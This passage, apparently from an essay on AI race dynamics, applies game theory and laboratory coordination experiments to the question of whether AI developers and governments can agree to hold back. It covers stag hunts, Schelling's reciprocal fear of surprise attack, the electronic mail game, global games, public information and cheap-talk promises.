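Independence is a strong assumption, because developers respond to the same laws, investors and news. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a law will bind all five rivals, and that without the law each would hold back half the time, independently of the others. Each rival then has a 95 percent chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is just over 90 percent, compared with 77 percent if their choices were fully independent. If all five always acted alike, an 80 percent chance for each would be enough to give an 80 percent chance that all hold back.

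The opposite kind of dependence makes little difference. At worst, no two developers race at the same time, so their individual chances of racing add up. Five rivals with a 4 percent chance each would then produce a 20 percent chance that someone races. Each would need to be 96 percent reliable, almost the same as in the independent case. Without a common rule, the trust that each developer must place in every other one is therefore close to its maximum, and such a rule can greatly reduce it.

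An agreement would also be easier to sustain if restraint remained worthwhile as long as no more than one of the five other developers raced. It would then be enough for each of them to be 83 percent reliable. Restraint might remain worthwhile if the one racer were far behind the rest, but this is less likely if the racer were a leading company or any developer able to build a system that nobody could control.

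### Coordination in the laboratory

Economists have tested many of these ideas by paying people to play coordination games. The best-known experiment on group size is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). According to Crawford, groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the smallest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. After each round, they normally learned only the smallest number.

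Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Each step up cost 10 cents and brought in 20 cents if everyone else chose at least as high, so a student needed to be 50 percent confident that all the others would do so for the step to pay off. In a group of 15, if the others chose independently, each of the 14 would have to be about 95 percent likely to choose at least that high.

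The students started with widely varying numbers, but by the tenth round 72 percent were choosing 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing higher numbers, which lowered the confidence threshold to zero. This time 84 percent chose 7 at once, and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the original cost, 84 percent of students were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game and wanted the better outcome, but their recent near-perfect cooperation did not last once trusting the others became risky again.

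Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds, despite having just seen cooperation fail in the larger group. When their partners changed every round, their choices showed no clear trend. Fixed pairs benefit both from their small size and from the chance to influence a partner's later choices.

Crawford explains the effect of group size by what happens when a few people stop cooperating. In randomly matched pairs, most people still meet a cooperative partner, so cooperating remains worthwhile and the group can recover. In a large group whose outcome depends on its least cooperative member, once one person stops cooperating, everyone else does better to stop as well.

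Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its minimum. Groups of nine usually settled at whatever median they had produced in the first round. This suggests that early expectations can last when no single person can spoil the outcome. But in *When and Why?*, a survey of these experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) caution that the median game also penalised departures differently and allowed players to lose money, so the two games differ in more than how many people must cooperate.

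Other researchers repeated the minimum game with groups of 6 to 14 and saw the same collapse. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, because researchers later found so many ways to prevent it. Coordination improves when the safe choice is less attractive, when people have more rounds in which to experiment without losing much, and when groups start small and add members who know the group's history. Letting players talk usually helps too.

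#### Testing the threshold

Several two-player experiments used games with a threshold of 0.8, as in the running example at c = 20. In a 1992 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, the safe choice was worth 800 points whatever the other player did. The risky choice was worth 1,000 if both players made it and nothing otherwise. Without communication, players overwhelmingly made the safe choice.

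Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck (2001) tested whether the threshold is all that matters. They used three games that all had a threshold of 0.8 but differed in how much a player lost by making a mistake. In each game, two stag hunters got 45 each and a lone stag hunter got nothing.

| Game | Hare when the other hunts stag | Hare when both hunt hare | Advantage of stag over hare |
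|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest incentive | 35 | 40 | 50 × (p − 0.8) |
| Middle incentive | 40 | 20 | 25 × (p − 0.8) |
| Weakest incentive | 42 | 12 | 15 × (p − 0.8) |

Devetag and Ortmann report that when incentives were stronger, players responded more to what they expected of others and their behaviour settled down faster. In the RAND model, the corresponding incentive is the advantage of restraint over racing, c × (p − p*). If g and c both doubled, the threshold would not change, but the loss from being on the wrong side of it would double. Higher stakes therefore do not necessarily favour restraint, since they also increase the pressure to race on a developer whose confidence is below the threshold.

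These three games also differed in the range of the hare payoff, which was 35 to 40 under the strongest incentive and 12 to 42 under the weakest. A later experiment, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, varied the incentive and the relative spread of the two options' payoffs separately, holding the other constant. Strengthening the incentive had no effect on how often people chose each option, but changing the relative spread changed their choices sharply.

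Raising the shared harm c from 20 to 40 lowers the confidence threshold for restraint from 0.8 to 0.4. It also widens the gap between the best and worst results of restraint from 36 to 56, while the gap for racing stays at 16. If decision-makers dislike this spread, a larger shared harm may encourage restraint less than the lower threshold implies.

Dal Bó and colleagues provide the broadest test. They combined data on 970 people from eight earlier experiments and ran new ones with students at Brown University. In the main version, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts in each of 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Hunting stag together always yielded 90 points and hunting hare together always yielded 60, but the payoffs for mismatched choices varied from game to game. The table shows six of the 16 games.

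| Hare when the other hunts stag | Stag when the other hunts hare | Threshold p* | Chose stag in round 1 | Chose stag in round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 0.91 | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 0.80 | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 0.62 | 47% | 20% |
| 45 | 20 | 0.47 | 59% | 40% |
| 45 | 30 | 0.40 | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 0.24 | 84% | 97% |

People generally chose stag more often when the threshold was lower, and the pattern grew stronger with experience. At a threshold of 0.8, half still chose stag in the last round, although against a partner equally likely to choose either, stag yielded 65 points on average and hare 72.5. At a threshold of 0.4, 80 percent chose stag, which made stag clearly the better choice for others too.

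In these new experiments, changing the threshold had little effect when it was above one half and a large effect when it was below. If AI developers behaved the same way, lowering their threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 would achieve much less than lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3.

Risk dominance did not determine the outcome either. At a threshold of 0.47, stag was risk dominant, but fewer people chose it in the last round than at 0.8. In another game, with a threshold of about 0.43, more than 90 percent of participants in one session came to choose stag, but fewer than 20 percent did in another session. In the earlier experiments, some groups cooperated perfectly by the eighth round even though hare was risk dominant. In the published version of their study, Dal Bó and colleagues (2021) report that people choose stag more often when it is risk dominant, but they again find large variation.

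Context also mattered. When new participants played only the game with a threshold of 0.62, the share choosing stag rose with experience to a high level, whereas it fell to 20 percent among those who played 16 games at once. To test whether the complexity of 16 games caused the difference, Dal Bó and colleagues gave other participants a single game with five choices instead of two. Behaviour hardly changed, so the difference remains unexplained.

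Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio (2000) found that people can learn a general habit of cooperation. Participants played 75 slightly different stag hunts with partners from a group of eight. The threshold changed at random between games, and the experimenters scrambled the labels so nobody could simply repeat an earlier choice. In games with a threshold above one half, cooperative choices rose from 65 percent in the first ten rounds to about 90 percent in the last ten. The participants also played many easier games, which may have helped them build trust.

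### From students to companies and states

Laboratory experiments are most useful for identifying causes. Participants see the same payoffs and know that everyone prefers the same outcome. If they still fail to coordinate, uncertainty about each other's choices must be enough to cause failure, even without hostility or conflicting interests. Experimenters can also change the size of a group or how much participants lose by misplacing their trust while keeping almost everything else the same, which is hardly possible with real companies or governments.

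The percentages themselves are a poor guide to how often AI developers would hold back. They differ greatly between groups of similar students playing the same game. Unlike a single student, companies and governments also have internal rivalries and specialists who can study a decision for months. It isn't clear whether these differences would make them more or less trusting than students.

The stakes also differ. In the experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues, a student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours. Dal Bó and colleagues found that people behaved much the same when they played for lottery tickets, which is meant to remove the effect of attitudes to risk. But the prize was only $35, so the result is weak evidence of how a government would treat a gamble with its own survival.

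Students also know the payoffs, which are shown on the screen. AI developers disagree about how much the winner would gain and how dangerous racing is, so they can doubt whether a rival wants shared restraint. In this respect, the experiments probably make coordination easier than it would be in practice.

Devetag and Ortmann criticise researchers in this field for paying little attention to how well their results apply outside the laboratory. They think real life is usually more favourable to coordination because people can talk, watch each other and meet again. AI companies have some of these advantages, since a handful of them deal with each other year after year, but much of their work is secret. The students in the experiments could also learn from repeated failures, because they lost only a few cents when they trusted the wrong partner and could try again in the next round. A country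 that falls behind in a race to AGI, or helps to cause a catastrophe, may not get another chance.

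## How small doubts spread

At c = 20 in the running example, a country needs to be 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back. To judge this, it has to consider how much the rival trusts it, because a rival that expects a race will race too. A country's doubts about whether its rival trusts it can therefore matter as much as its doubts about the rival's aims.

### Fear of the other side's fear

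*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Schelling was writing about nuclear war, in which two countries that both prefer peace to a successful surprise attack might still attack, each to forestall the other.

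He wanted to know whether this could happen between rational players. In one of his examples, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attacks at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality, and both sides know these chances. A deliberate attack then makes sense only if the other side's chance of a mistaken attack is above 50 percent. If both chances are lower, each side can see that the other has no good reason to strike, so neither attacks deliberately, and fear of the other side's fear does not make an attack more likely.

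The corresponding limit in the running example is 20 percent. If each country has a known 10 percent chance of racing against its government's wishes, perhaps because a company disobeys, both governments still choose restraint. If country 2's chance is instead 25 percent, country 1 races, and country 2 expects this and races too. A doubt that both sides know about therefore either leaves their choices unchanged or makes both race.

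Small risks also add up over time. A 2 percent chance of a breach each month becomes a 22 percent chance over a year. In Schelling's version where the two sides take turns, the side that moves first attacks immediately if the other side's total chance of a later mistake is above the limit. An AI race leaves more room to recover, because a country that sees its rival accelerate can usually still respond.

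Doubts multiply if fear makes mistakes more likely. When a householder confronts a burglar, a nervous householder is more likely to shoot. This makes the burglar nervous, which frightens the householder further. Suppose each of two developers has a 5 percent chance of racing when it has no fear of the other, and each percentage point in the rival's chance of racing adds 0.8 points to its own. Both chances then rise to 25 percent, which is over the limit. If each point added only 0.5 points, they would settle at 10 percent.

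Calm and rational players can produce the same spiral through their warning systems. A country that is more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so it is more likely to respond to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Governments that watch for secret AI training runs could do the same, each accepting weaker and weaker reports as grounds for racing. Schelling points out that the richer side may gain by paying to improve the other's warning system, because the other's false alarms endanger both.

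### Telling defence from offence

Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but that fleet could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. Germany had reason to feel threatened whatever Britain intended.

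Jervis explains why the stag hunt is harder for states than for hunters. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, so a peaceful rival may become dangerous. Officials may also overlook the cooperative outcome. In a 1903 memorandum on whether to build a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, the British army compared the results if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

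The dilemma nearly disappears when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, whereas heavy mobile guns are especially useful for breaking through enemy forts. If peaceful states buy only forts, they can recognise each other, and they get a warning when a neighbour starts buying guns. They can also agree to ban the guns while still allowing forts.

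A rival that sees only the size of an AI developer's budget and the number of its chips will find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Tests for dangerous abilities and methods of containing a model are mostly defensive, like forts, since they do little to help a developer build a stronger model. But a lot of work serves both purposes. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a data centre that runs safety tests can also train the next model.

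Jervis notes that aggressors also want defences. In 1936 the German foreign minister remarked that once Germany had fortified its western border against France, the countries of central Europe would begin to see their foreign policies differently. Safety research could similarly encourage racing. If better methods of control cut the shared harm from 20 to 10, racing would become the dominant strategy in the running example, and two countries that had been holding back would each drop from 60 to 50. (Two countries that were already racing would each rise from 40 to 50.) A rival could therefore have reason to worry about a safety breakthrough even if it were sure the work had no other use.

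Jervis asks both whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell the two apart. The world is "doubly dangerous" if attack is easier and looks the same as defence, as European leaders believed was the case before 1914. AI development would come close to this if even a short lead were decisive and safety work looked like capability work from outside. States that can survive a betrayal can wait to see what others do. In the running example, a country can also wait if it would lose less by being the only one to hold back.

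### The electronic mail game

Even two countries that have no doubts about each other's aims can fail to cooperate if each is unsure what the other knows. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows this with an example related to an older puzzle, in which two generals will win only if they attack together, but their messengers may not get through.

This version uses the payoffs from the running example and the starting probabilities from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. There is a 51 percent chance that the danger is low (c = 10), which makes racing dominant, and a 49 percent chance that it is high (c = 20), in which case each country will hold back if it is at least 80 percent confident that the other will too. Only country 1 learns which is true. If the danger is high, country 1's computer automatically sends a message to country 2's computer, and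 the two computers automatically reply to each other until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost. Each country then sees how many messages its own computer sent and chooses whether to race or hold back.

| Who is deciding | What it has seen | Highest possible confidence that the other holds back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | The danger is low | Makes no difference | Races |
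| Country 2 | No message | Under 1% | Races |
| Country 1 | The danger is high, but no reply came | 49.7% | Races |
| Country 2 | One message, but no answer to its reply | 49.7% | Races |
| Country 1 | One reply, but nothing after that | 49.7% | Races |

If country 2 receives nothing, the danger is almost certainly low and country 1 is racing, so country 2 races.

Suppose the danger is high and country 1 has received no reply. Either its message was lost, which had a 1 percent chance, or the message arrived and the reply was lost, which had a 0.99 percent chance. The two explanations are almost equally likely. In the first case, country 2 received nothing and will race, so country 1 can be at most 49.7 percent confident that country 2 will hold back. Country 1 needs to be 80 percent confident to hold back itself, so it races.

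Country 2 faces the same problem if it received one message but no answer to its reply. Its reply may have been lost, in which case country 1 is in the position just described and will race. The odds of this are again nearly even, so country 2 races. The same reasoning applies after any larger number of messages.

On average, the computers send a hundred messages before one is lost. By then both countries know that the danger is high, each knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. They still race because it is not *common knowledge* that the danger is high. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the high danger were common knowledge, shared restraint would be an equilibrium.

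The countries would do better with less communication. If country 1 could send one message and country 2 could not reply, country 1 would be 99 percent sure that the message had arrived. It could hold back, and country 2 could do the same on receiving the message. Allowing replies hurts cooperation because if country 1 expects a reply and none comes, its confidence that the message arrived falls from 99 percent to about 50 percent.

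Few people would follow such a chain of reasoning for long, and governments can choose when to stop writing. But the result does not depend entirely on the artificial setting. *Faulty Communication* finds that it still holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. It may also hold when the players decide whether to communicate.

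The result depends on the threshold. If high danger meant a harm of 40, a country would need only 40 percent confidence. Country 1 could then hold back even if it received no reply, because it would still be 49.7 percent sure that its message had arrived. Knowing this, country 2 could hold back whenever it received the message.

### Common belief instead of common knowledge

Cooperation would hardly ever happen if it required strict common knowledge, because almost any message can fail. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) offers a weaker condition, called *common belief*. A fact is common belief at the 80 percent level if everyone thinks it at least 80 percent likely, everyone thinks it at least 80 percent likely that everyone thinks this, and so on.

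Finding an event with two properties is enough to establish this, without checking an endless list of beliefs. Whenever the event happens, everyone thinks it at least 80 percent likely that it has happened, and everyone thinks the fact in question is at least 80 percent likely.

A public broadcast can be such an event. Suppose a station announces the news whenever the danger is high, and each country has a 5 percent chance of missing the announcement, independently of the other. A country that hears it knows that the danger is high and is 95 percent sure that the other country heard it too. If both countries hold back when they hear it, that country can be 95 percent confident that the other will hold back, which is more than the 80 percent required. The broadcast would still work if each country had a 15 percent chance of missing it, because confidence would be 85 percent.

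The broadcast works despite a 5 percent chance of failure, while the e-mails do not work even with a 1 percent chance. In the e-mail game, neither country can be sure that its last message arrived, so common belief that the danger is high never rises above 49.7 percent, however many messages get through. Developers may therefore achieve less with many private assurances than with one announcement, if each side is fairly sure that the other has heard and understood it.

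Common belief makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Two countries that both hear the broadcast may still race if each expects the other to ignore it.

### When each side makes its own estimate of the danger

In the e-mail game, the danger is either low or high and one country knows which. AI developers are more likely to have somewhat different estimates of the danger. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies *global games*, in which chance picks the payoffs from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a small private error. The paper proves that, with two players and two choices each, step-by-step elimination of bad choices leads the players to the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

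In the running example, suppose neither country knows c exactly. Each makes a private estimate with a typical error of 1 and acts as if its estimate were right. Neither has other information about c, so each thinks the rival's estimate is as likely to be above its own as below it.

A country whose estimate is below 16 races, because racing is then better for it whatever its rival does. A country with an estimate of 17 would prefer shared restraint, but only if it were 94 percent confident that its rival would hold back. It can be at most 76 percent confident, because there is a 24 percent chance that the rival's estimate is below 16, so it races too. The same reasoning leads a country to race at any estimate up to about 17.8, even if its rival would hold back at every estimate above 16.

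Each country can work this out about the other, so a country with an estimate of 18 has to worry about rivals with estimates below 17.8, not just below 16, and it races. Repeating the argument raises the limit below which a country races to about 19.2, then 20.3, then 21.3, and eventually towards 32.

The process stops at 32 because a country with that estimate can be 50 percent confident that its rival's estimate is higher and that the rival will hold back. The expected harm that racing adds is half of 32, which equals the first-mover gain of 16. The cutoff is twice the first-mover gain (c = 2g), the point at which restraint becomes risk dominant. Between 16 and 32, the countries race even though both prefer shared restraint and neither would want to leave it.

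Better private estimates do not solve the problem. If the typical error were 0.1 instead of 1, the argument would need more, shorter steps but would reach the same conclusion. Two countries that both put the harm at 20 would be practically certain that it was above 16 and that the other thought so too. They would still race because each could imagine a rival who imagines a rival, and so on, whose estimate is below 16. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out how large an effect a "grain of doubt" can have, and note that van Damme linked this to Schelling's work on surprise attacks. In Schelling's basic model, the doubts stay limited because both sides know exactly how large those doubts are.

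This is a lot of reasoning to expect of a government, but Morris and Shin show that a simpler rule leads to the same choice. Each player estimates the payoffs, treats the others' behaviour as completely unknown and chooses what is best on that assumption. With two players, this means giving even odds to each of the rival's choices. A cautious official might follow this rule without ever having heard of global games. The stag hunt experiments by Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that people do not always follow it. However, the participants knew the payoffs exactly, so the experiments did not test global games directly.

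#### What the theorem assumes

A unique outcome requires a range of possible payoffs that includes some where racing is best whatever the rival does and others where restraint is best whatever the rival does. The model of Abraham and colleagues includes only the first kind, because racing is always the better reply to a rival who races.

With these payoffs, a global game still rules out restraint when the danger is below 32, because the argument for racing there needs only the lower end of the range. But it does not ensure restraint above 32. If each country expects the other to race at every level of danger, both will race even at c = 80.

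In the variant considered earlier, where disaster can happen only if a racer finishes first, restraint can also be dominant. If a lone racer has a 70 percent chance of winning, racing is dominant when c is below about 23 and restraint is dominant when c is above about 53. The advantage of restraint is 0.7c − 16 against a restrained rival and 0.3c − 16 against a racing one. If the rival is equally likely to do either, the average is 0.5c − 16, so the cutoff is again 32. Doubts now spread down from the high estimates as well as up from the low ones. A country with an estimate of 50 can expect some rivals to hold back whatever others do, which makes its own restraint safer, and the same reasoning applies to successively lower estimates until it reaches 32. This requires countries to consider a harm above 53 possible, though not necessarily likely.

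#### More developers

The cutoff is much higher when restraint requires everyone to take part. In the earlier example of six developers with the original payoffs, a developer at the cutoff doesn't know where its estimate ranks. There is therefore only a one-in-six chance that its estimate is the lowest and that all five others will hold back. Restraint is worthwhile only if a sixth of c is more than 16, so the cutoff is 96 instead of 32.

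Such figures depend on developers having identical incentives and choosing between two options. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner show in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that small private errors still lead to a unique outcome with any number of players and actions, provided that higher actions by some make higher actions more attractive to others. But the outcome may depend on fine details of the errors. If developers choose among many speeds, there may be no formula as simple as 2g.

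### What public information changes

Besides having private estimates, developers read the same news and published research, which weakens the case for a single outcome. The reasoning that leads to 32 relies on each country treating its rival's estimate as equally likely to be above or below its own, and it fails when there is a public estimate that both trust.

Suppose an international panel puts the harm at 28 with a typical error of 1, while each country's private estimate has a typical error of 5. A country with a private estimate of 20 will raise its estimate of the harm to about 27.7 and see a 93 percent chance that its rival's private estimate is above 20. If it expects the rival to hold back whenever the rival's estimate is above 20, it has far more than the 58 percent confidence it needs. Shared restraint is an equilibrium again, although c is below 32. Shared racing is also an equilibrium,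 since a country that expects its rival to disregard the panel will race.

Public news can therefore have a larger effect than its content seems to justify. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets that react strongly when a central banker repeats something everybody already knew. Traders learn little about the economy from the statement, but they learn what other traders have just heard. Similarly, a joint report on AI risk might change developers' behaviour even if every expert at every company already agreed with it.

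Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries will keep accelerating AI development until they have coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks. A single assessment given openly to both Washington and Beijing would therefore be more useful than identical secret briefings, because each government would know what the other had read. The two governments could produce such an assessment through the dialogue they agreed to in September 2026.

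Both sides must also believe the assessment, and each must expect the other to believe it. Officials in Beijing might dismiss an American company's public warning about its own models as an attempt to slow China down. If each government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the other accepts an assessment, and that a government which rejects it will race, the assessment cannot support restraint when each needs to be 80 percent confident that the other will hold back. It could if 60 percent were enough. Scientists from both countries might therefore achieve more by agreeing on a rough lower limit for the danger than by publishing a precise figure that one side disputes.

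Publicity also has risks for those who want restraint. After a credible public finding that the harm was below 16, every developer would know that its rivals had good reason to race. Strong public information can also make it stable for both sides to race where private doubts alone would have led them to hold back, as they do when the harm is above 32 in the variant with a 70 percent chance of winning. Two governments could accept the same alarming report and keep racing because each expected the other to.

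## What promises achieve when talk is free

If two rivals would both rather hold back, each could tell the other that it will. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why AI leaders have not done this, and what would stop them if they talked and decided to pause together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk to humanity, yet they keep building it. They are rich and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances.

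AI developers may have no reason to believe one another's promises. Game theorists call statements *cheap talk* if they bind nobody and the speaker gives up nothing by making them. In theory, cheap talk can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, but economists disagree about how much it can help in an assurance game.

### A promise that anyone would make

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises to cooperate are worthless in some stag hunts. The running example is one of them. With c at 20, the argument goes as follows:

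1. A promise of restraint costs nothing and binds nobody, so it leaves the payoffs unchanged.
2. A country that intends to hold back wants its rival to hold back too, because it then gets 60 instead of 24.
3. A country that intends to race also wants its rival to hold back, because it then gets 56 instead of 40.
4. If a promise has any chance of persuading the rival, both kinds of country will therefore make it.

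A listener that understands this learns nothing from its rival's promise. If it was 70 percent confident of the rival's restraint beforehand, it is still 70 percent confident afterwards. It needs to be 80 percent confident to hold back, so it races. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". This argument led Harsanyi to change his mind in 1995.

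Step 3 holds throughout the basic RAND model, where a racer always gains g from its rival's restraint, but it does not hold in every stag hunt. In Skyrms's basic version, hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, so a hare hunter gains nothing by lying.

The argument also assumes that racers promise restraint as readily as everyone else. Suppose that countries that intend to hold back always say so, but only half of those that intend to race are willing to lie. A promise then raises a listener's confidence from 70 to 82 percent, which is enough. For a promise to convince a listener who starts at 50 percent, at least three quarters of racers would have to be unwilling to lie.

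### Who has a reason to lie?

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) distinguish two qualities that make a promise credible. A promise is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker would want to make it only when it was true. The table applies both tests to a plan for dinner and to a promise of restraint.

| Promise | Would the speaker keep it if the listener acted on it? | Would a speaker who meant to break it still want the listener to act on it? |
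|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to this restaurant," to a friend who wants to eat together | Yes | No |
| "We will hold back," when c = 20 | Yes: 60 for keeping it, 56 for breaking it | Yes: 56 if the listener holds back, 40 if not |
| "We will hold back," when c = 10 | No: 60 for keeping it, 66 for breaking it | Yes: 66 if the listener holds back, 50 if not |

The plan for dinner passes both tests, so the friend can safely believe it. In the prisoner's dilemma at c = 10, the promise of restraint fails both, and a listener who believed it would race anyway. At c = 20, the promise is self-committing but not self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin take Aumann's objection to such promises seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

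*Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk* (Baliga and Morris, 2002) identifies conditions under which players can truthfully reveal their private information, one of which is that messages are self-signaling. This condition is little help in the RAND model, because a promise of restraint would be self-signaling only if g were zero or less, and then nobody would have a reason to race.

A better reason for hope is that a country may make its promise before deciding whether to race. Farrell pointed out in 1988 that Aumann's argument is compelling if players choose their action before they speak, but that matters are much less clear if they speak first. At c = 20, a country would race only if it expected its rival to race. If its promise persuades the rival to hold back, the country does better by keeping its word. When both countries know that c is 20 for each of them, a country that breaks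 its promise must therefore doubt that its rival believed the promise.

Whether people believe promises depends partly on habit. Rational people can always treat talk as meaningless, and if everyone does so, nobody has a reason to speak truthfully. Farrell and Rabin consider this implausible for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

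Farrell and Rabin find some support for their view in the law on price-fixing. If one of two competing firms proposes that both cut output to raise prices, its promise is not self-signaling, since the firm would gain from the other's cut even if it planned to cheat. Yet antitrust law discourages such conversations, and experiments generally suggest that this is justified. AI companies that discuss slowing down together may have to worry about the same law.

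Ellingsen and Östling (2009), in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, show how a slight preference for honesty could make talk effective. They assume that people reason only a few steps ahead. The simplest player that others imagine facing acts at random but truthfully says what it will do, because it sees nothing to gain by lying. A player who expects to meet someone like this believes what it hears. A player who reasons one step further expects to be believed, so it promises to cooperate and does. In a stag hunt with one speaker, two players who both reason this far will cooperate. The model describes people facing a situation for the first time, and AI companies that have dealt with each other for years may have learned to be less trusting.

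### Promises in the laboratory

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, compared games in which one player could announce an intention with games in which both could. One of the games was the stag hunt described earlier, where the risky choice paid 1,000 points only if both players made it. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, both players made the risky choice in none of the games without messages, 53 percent of those with one-way messages and 90 percent of those with two-way messages. But this game does not test Aumann's argument, because a player who makes the safe choice gets 800 points whatever the other does.

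Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested it by changing the payoffs. They recruited 160 people at the University of Manchester, and each played ten rounds with a different partner in each round. Some played the same game as in the 1992 experiment. Others played a version in which the safe choice was worth 700 points if the partner also played safe and 900 if the partner took the risk. This gave players who meant to play safe a reason to lie. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer.

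Without messages, people nearly always failed to cooperate in either game. When players could communicate, more than 80 percent of the messages in each game were promises to take the risk. When both players promised, both kept their word 93 percent of the time in the original game but only 25 percent of the time in the altered one. Given how others behaved, the most profitable strategy in the altered game was to promise cooperation and then play safe.

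Charness ran a similar test in Barcelona with 252 people and got a very different result. In each pair, one player marked an intended choice on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other player before both chose. In all three stag hunts Charness used, a player who intended to play safe had a reason to lie. The games' confidence thresholds, calculated from the payoffs, were 0.67, 0.86 and 0.88. The senders promised to take the risk 95 percent of the time, and 94 percent of those who promised kept their word.

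The table shows how often both players cooperated in each experiment.

| Game | Reason to lie? | No messages | One-way messages | Two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 experiment | No | 0% | 53% | 90% |
| Manchester, same game | No | 2% | – | 70% |
| Manchester, altered game | Yes | 5.5% | – | 18.5% |
| Barcelona, three stag hunts | Yes | 16% | 86% | – |
| Barcelona, altered Manchester game | Yes | – | 84% | – |
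| Barcelona, prisoner's dilemma | Yes | – | 2% | – |

In all three experiments, messages made cooperation in a stag hunt more common. The results differ on how much messages help when players have a reason to lie. The payoffs alone can't explain this difference, because Charness also used the altered Manchester game and found that 84 percent of pairs cooperated. Charness suggests that two-way messages may be harder to interpret, that a written promise may be taken more seriously than a computer message, or that people in the two places expected different things of each other.

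Experiments have given conflicting results on whether pairs cooperate more when one player sends a message or when both do. Ellingsen and Östling cite a study by Burton, Loomes and Sefton (2005) in which 52 percent of pairs cooperated with one-way messages and 34 percent with two-way messages, the reverse of the 1992 result.

In the altered Manchester game, taking the risk was worthwhile only if a player was at least 87.5 percent confident that the other would take it too. Only half of players took the risk after both had promised to. In Barcelona, with the same payoffs, 89 percent of senders who promised to take the risk did so, just enough to make trusting them worthwhile. Even when the payoffs are the same, then, how reliable a promise is depends on how reliable people in that group expect it to be.

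In the prisoner's dilemma, 79 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. This suggests that honesty alone does not explain why the students in Barcelona kept their promises in the stag hunts. They kept them because they expected the other player to believe them, which made keeping the promise profitable.

Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing by having senders choose their action before writing the message, and receivers knew this. This time, 82 percent of senders promised to cooperate, but only 57 percent of those had chosen to. Results differed widely between the groups of six in which people played. In two groups nearly everyone cooperated, in two others cooperation soon collapsed, and the remaining two were still divided after ten rounds.

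Talk can also do harm. In the altered Manchester game, the share of pairs in which one player took the risk and the other played safe rose from 27 percent without messages to 47 percent with them. The player who took the risk got nothing and was in the position of a country that holds back alone.

Clark and colleagues tried a third game that removed the reason to lie, since a player who meant to play safe did better if the partner did too. People then kept most of their agreements, but they promised to take the risk of cooperating only about half the time and still usually ended up playing safe. Playing safe together was worth 900 points and cooperating was worth 1,000, so they had little to gain from cooperating. Developers who think shared racing is only slightly worse than shared restraint might likewise not try to agree on restraint, even if they trusted each other's word.

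### When a rival might race whatever happens

Players in these experiments could see each other's payoffs, but a government can't be sure that its rival wants shared restraint at all. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) examines what talk can achieve when each side's preferences are private.

Two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost k, which only it knows and which may be financial, political or moral. If it builds alone, it also gains a small advantage m. A government that does not build while its rival does loses d, which is larger than any possible k. (Baliga and Sjöström write c for k and μ for m.)

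A government whose cost is below m will build whatever it expects of its rival. All other governments would prefer that nobody build, but they will build if they think the rival is likely enough to. If q is the probability that the rival builds, a government builds when

k < (1 − q) × m + q × d.

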